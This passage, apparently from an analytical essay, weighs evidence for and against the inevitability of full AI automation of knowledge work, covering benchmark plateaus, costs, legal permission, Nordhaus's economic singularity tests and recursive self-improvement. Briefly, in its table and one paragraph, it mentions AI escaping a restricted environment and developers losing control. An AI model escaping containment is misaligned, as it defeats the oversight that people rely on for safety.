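| Ability | Scores level off while developers keep using more computing power | About ten years, with several different methods | The outcome; mostly the date if only one method stalls |
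| Ability | AI keeps failing the same set of tasks, and the set stops shrinking | Five or more generations of models, including a new method | The outcome |
| Continuation | The major powers halt AI development and inspectors confirm it | Several decades, including changes of government and a serious crisis | The date at first, then increasingly the outcome |
| Cost | Finished work from AI costs more than the same work from people | Twenty years or more | The date; the outcome if AI has also stopped getting cheaper |
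| Cost and permission | Pay and employment both keep rising in occupations where AI does most of the tasks | Twenty to thirty years | The outcome, but weakly |
| Permission | Countries that let AI do any work gain no advantage over countries that reserve work for people | Twenty years from when AI can do the work | The outcome |
| Survival | Developers lose control of AI more often, or with worse results, as it improves | Several generations of models | The outcome |

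A plateau in scores is evidence of a limit on AI's ability only if computing power keeps growing. If scores level off because investors stop paying for data centres, nobody learns whether bigger ones would have helped. If developers use a thousand times as much computing power and scores barely move, scaling up the same methods further is unlikely to work. Developers could still find another method, as LeCun hopes to, so a plateau in language models alone would mainly delay full automation. The total score is also slow to show a plateau, because for years a curve that will stop at 85% looks like one that will reach 100%.

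The list of tasks that AI fails at is a better guide, although some tasks are harder, and several generations of models will fail at them before one succeeds. If the list stopped getting shorter, developers could collect more feedback on the remaining tasks and try again. If AI still could not do them, the case for a permanent limit would be much stronger.

Cost would count against inevitability if chips and training methods had both stopped improving and AI was still more expensive than a person at work such as advising a client through a divorce. The cost of AI has to include failed attempts and the time people spend checking its work. A high price alone is not enough, because most prices in computing have fallen for decades.

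Rising wages would count against inevitability only if employment rose too, and twenty years of both would be stronger evidence than five. Average pay can rise while most of the jobs vanish, and workers who do the last unautomated step of a process can earn very good money shortly before a machine takes it over. In Restrepo's model, no one can earn more than the cost of the computing that would replace them. If computing kept getting cheaper while accountants' pay and numbers kept growing, accountants would probably be doing something that computing cannot replace.

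Comparing countries tests the argument from competition that Barnett and his co-founders rely on. One country might let AI practise law, teach and audit companies while its neighbour reserves all three for people. If the first country grows much richer, the neighbour will feel the pressure they describe. If the two are equally rich twenty years later, the neighbour will not face that pressure to change its laws. The twenty years should start only when AI can do the work well, because a country gains little from letting AI do these jobs badly.

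It would be hard to tell early on whether an agreement to halt AI development would last. Suppose such an agreement is equally likely to be fragile, with a 5% chance of collapse each year, or robust, with a 0.2% chance. If it survives ten years, the probability that it is robust rises to 62%. After thirty years it is 81%, and after fifty it is 92%. A halt that held for fifty years would count strongly against unconditional inevitability, which implies that people cannot choose to halt AI development and stick to that choice.

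A catastrophe could end the process of automation, but nobody might be left to record it, so the evidence has to come from smaller accidents. A single escape from a restricted environment, followed by repairs, is weak evidence either way. If accidents grew worse with each generation of models despite the repairs, both a disaster and government intervention would be more likely.

### What would raise confidence

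Because the claim covers all knowledge work, the most useful evidence comes from the jobs that should be hardest to automate. If most people chose an AI therapist when a human one cost the same, that would be much stronger evidence than another million automated invoices. So would a country letting AI decide criminal cases without its citizens asking for the human judges back. Changes to the laws that reserve work for people would also be useful evidence. If Utah's experiment ended in a permanent change to the law and dozens of countries copied it within a decade, legal permission for AI to do that work would look much more secure.

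The strongest evidence of growing ability would be a series of models that each completed tasks no earlier model could, especially tasks that a computer can't mark. As a simple test, researchers could take the experiment behind the agents' failed conference papers, repeat it every year with new unpublished papers, and see whether the grades improve.

AI might also start to speed up its own development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) estimates when this acceleration would sustain itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. It tentatively calculates that this would happen if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. At 15%, a ten-point gain would make research about four times as productive. Outsiders can't currently check whether AI meets this threshold. The paper recommends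 that AI companies publish how fast their training methods are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

If the condition held, full automation would probably come sooner. It would also be somewhat more likely to come at all, because progress would no longer depend on a limited supply of human researchers. But faster AI research would not satisfy customers who want novels written by a human.

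### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Economic statistics might give an early warning. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) proposes tests for whether computers are about to make the economy grow explosively. It defines the singularity as the time when growth passes 20% a year.

His argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when prices change. Suppose the price of machines halves relative to wages. If the elasticity is 1.25, firms use about 2.4 times as many machines per worker, so their spending on machines rises by 19% relative to their spending on wages. If it is 0.5, they use only about 1.4 times as many, and their relative spending on machines falls by 29%. Machines therefore gain a larger share of the economy as they get cheaper only if the elasticity is above one.

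Nordhaus writes the growth of output as

g(Y) = θ × [g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − θ) × g(L)

Here g is the growth rate, Y is output, A is the productivity of capital, K is capital and L is labour. The weight θ is capital's importance in production, which in a competitive economy equals its share of income. If the elasticity is above one and capital keeps improving, θ rises towards one. Growth then depends almost entirely on capital, and since the economy produces its own capital, faster growth leads to still faster growth. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed number of workers and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth explodes after about 70 years.

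People keep working in this simulation, and by year 80 their wages are growing by 200% a year. A singularity in Nordhaus's sense could therefore happen without full automation, or the reverse.

He looked for six signs in American data.

| Sign | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| The elasticity between capital and labour is above one | Unclear: it is close to one |
| Productivity growth is speeding up | No: it peaked in the 1950s |
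| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but it would reach 80% only around 2100 |
| Capital is growing ever faster compared with output | No |
| Computers, software and similar capital are a growing share of all capital | Yes, but they are more than a century from dominating |
| Industries outside information technology show rapid gains that official figures for computers had missed | No |

Nordhaus uses 80% as the level for capital's share because growth in his simulation passes 20% a year at about the time the share passes that level. He concluded that the singularity is not near. The economist Robin Hanson had already discussed an earlier version of the tests in a post called *Failed Singularity Model*, because four of the six predictions had the wrong sign. In the published version (Nordhaus 2021), Nordhaus also looked for rapidly falling capital prices and accelerating wages and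 found neither, according to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Newer data exist for two of the signs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew by 2.2% a year from late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026. That is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, but the same as the average since 1947. Total factor productivity, the measure Nordhaus used, accounts for capital as well as labour and still shows no acceleration. It rose by 1.0% in 2025, according to the Bureau's *Productivity* page, the same rate he reported for 2000 to 2014.

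Capital's share of output has continued to rise. Workers received 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, which leaves a non-labour share of 47%. If that share grew by about half a percentage point a year, the pace Nordhaus found after 2000, it would reach 80% in around 70 years, so his date of 2100 still looks about right. But Indeed Hiring Lab puts labour's share in the early 1950s at 65%, and at the average pace since then, the non-labour share would take another 200 years to reach 80%.

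It is also doubtful that AI explains the record. Gulf Daily News reports that labour's share has been falling for decades, partly because unions have weakened and work has moved abroad. A single quarter's figure is even weaker evidence. Hiring Lab gave labour's share for early 2026 as 54.1%, but by August the official figure for the same quarter was 53.7%, a revision nearly as large as a year of Nordhaus's trend.

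Even if every test stayed negative, the results would be stronger evidence that a singularity is distant than that it will never happen. One reader of the forum summary objects that Nordhaus relies on a small amount of fairly short-term data, and expects the present slow growth to continue for a while, delaying any acceleration by at least 20 to 40 years. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) shows that an economy could reach runaway growth even if capital and labour start out as poor substitutes. In its model, capital produces data and data makes capital more productive, until machines can replace people at each task. An economy that fails the elasticity test today could therefore still reach a singularity later.

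The statistics may also lag behind automation. Nordhaus himself points out that going from two pilots in a cockpit to one doubles output per pilot, while going from one to none raises it without limit. An economy that still needed one person at every critical step might look ordinary until shortly before it needed none. Weak growth also doesn't prove that automation is losing its funding. In the model by Edhan and Hellman, further automation can increase the funding available for automation even while it lowers output, if it moves enough income to the owners of capital and AI, who then reinvest it.

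### Observations that fit either outcome

An observation helps decide between two views only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Suppose an expert predicts that AI will replace radiologists within ten years, and it doesn't. If AI will one day do all knowledge work, there might have been a 90% chance that a prediction this early would fail. If it never will, the chance was 100%. Someone who was 95% sure of full automation should now be 94.5% sure. Twenty independent misses like this would lower that to about 70%, but forecasters read the same news and copy each other, so their misses are rarely independent.

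One saturated benchmark is just as uninformative. Suppose AI is certain to master a mathematics test if it will eventually do all knowledge work, and has a 95% chance of mastering it even if some work will always need people. A person who was 80% sure of full automation should move only to 81% when the top score reaches 100%.

A crash in the share prices of AI companies would probably delay investment, as the crash of 2000 did for internet companies, but it would not show that the technology had reached a limit. Small changes in employment are also consistent with full automation either happening or not happening, and labour's record low share of income is too, for now.
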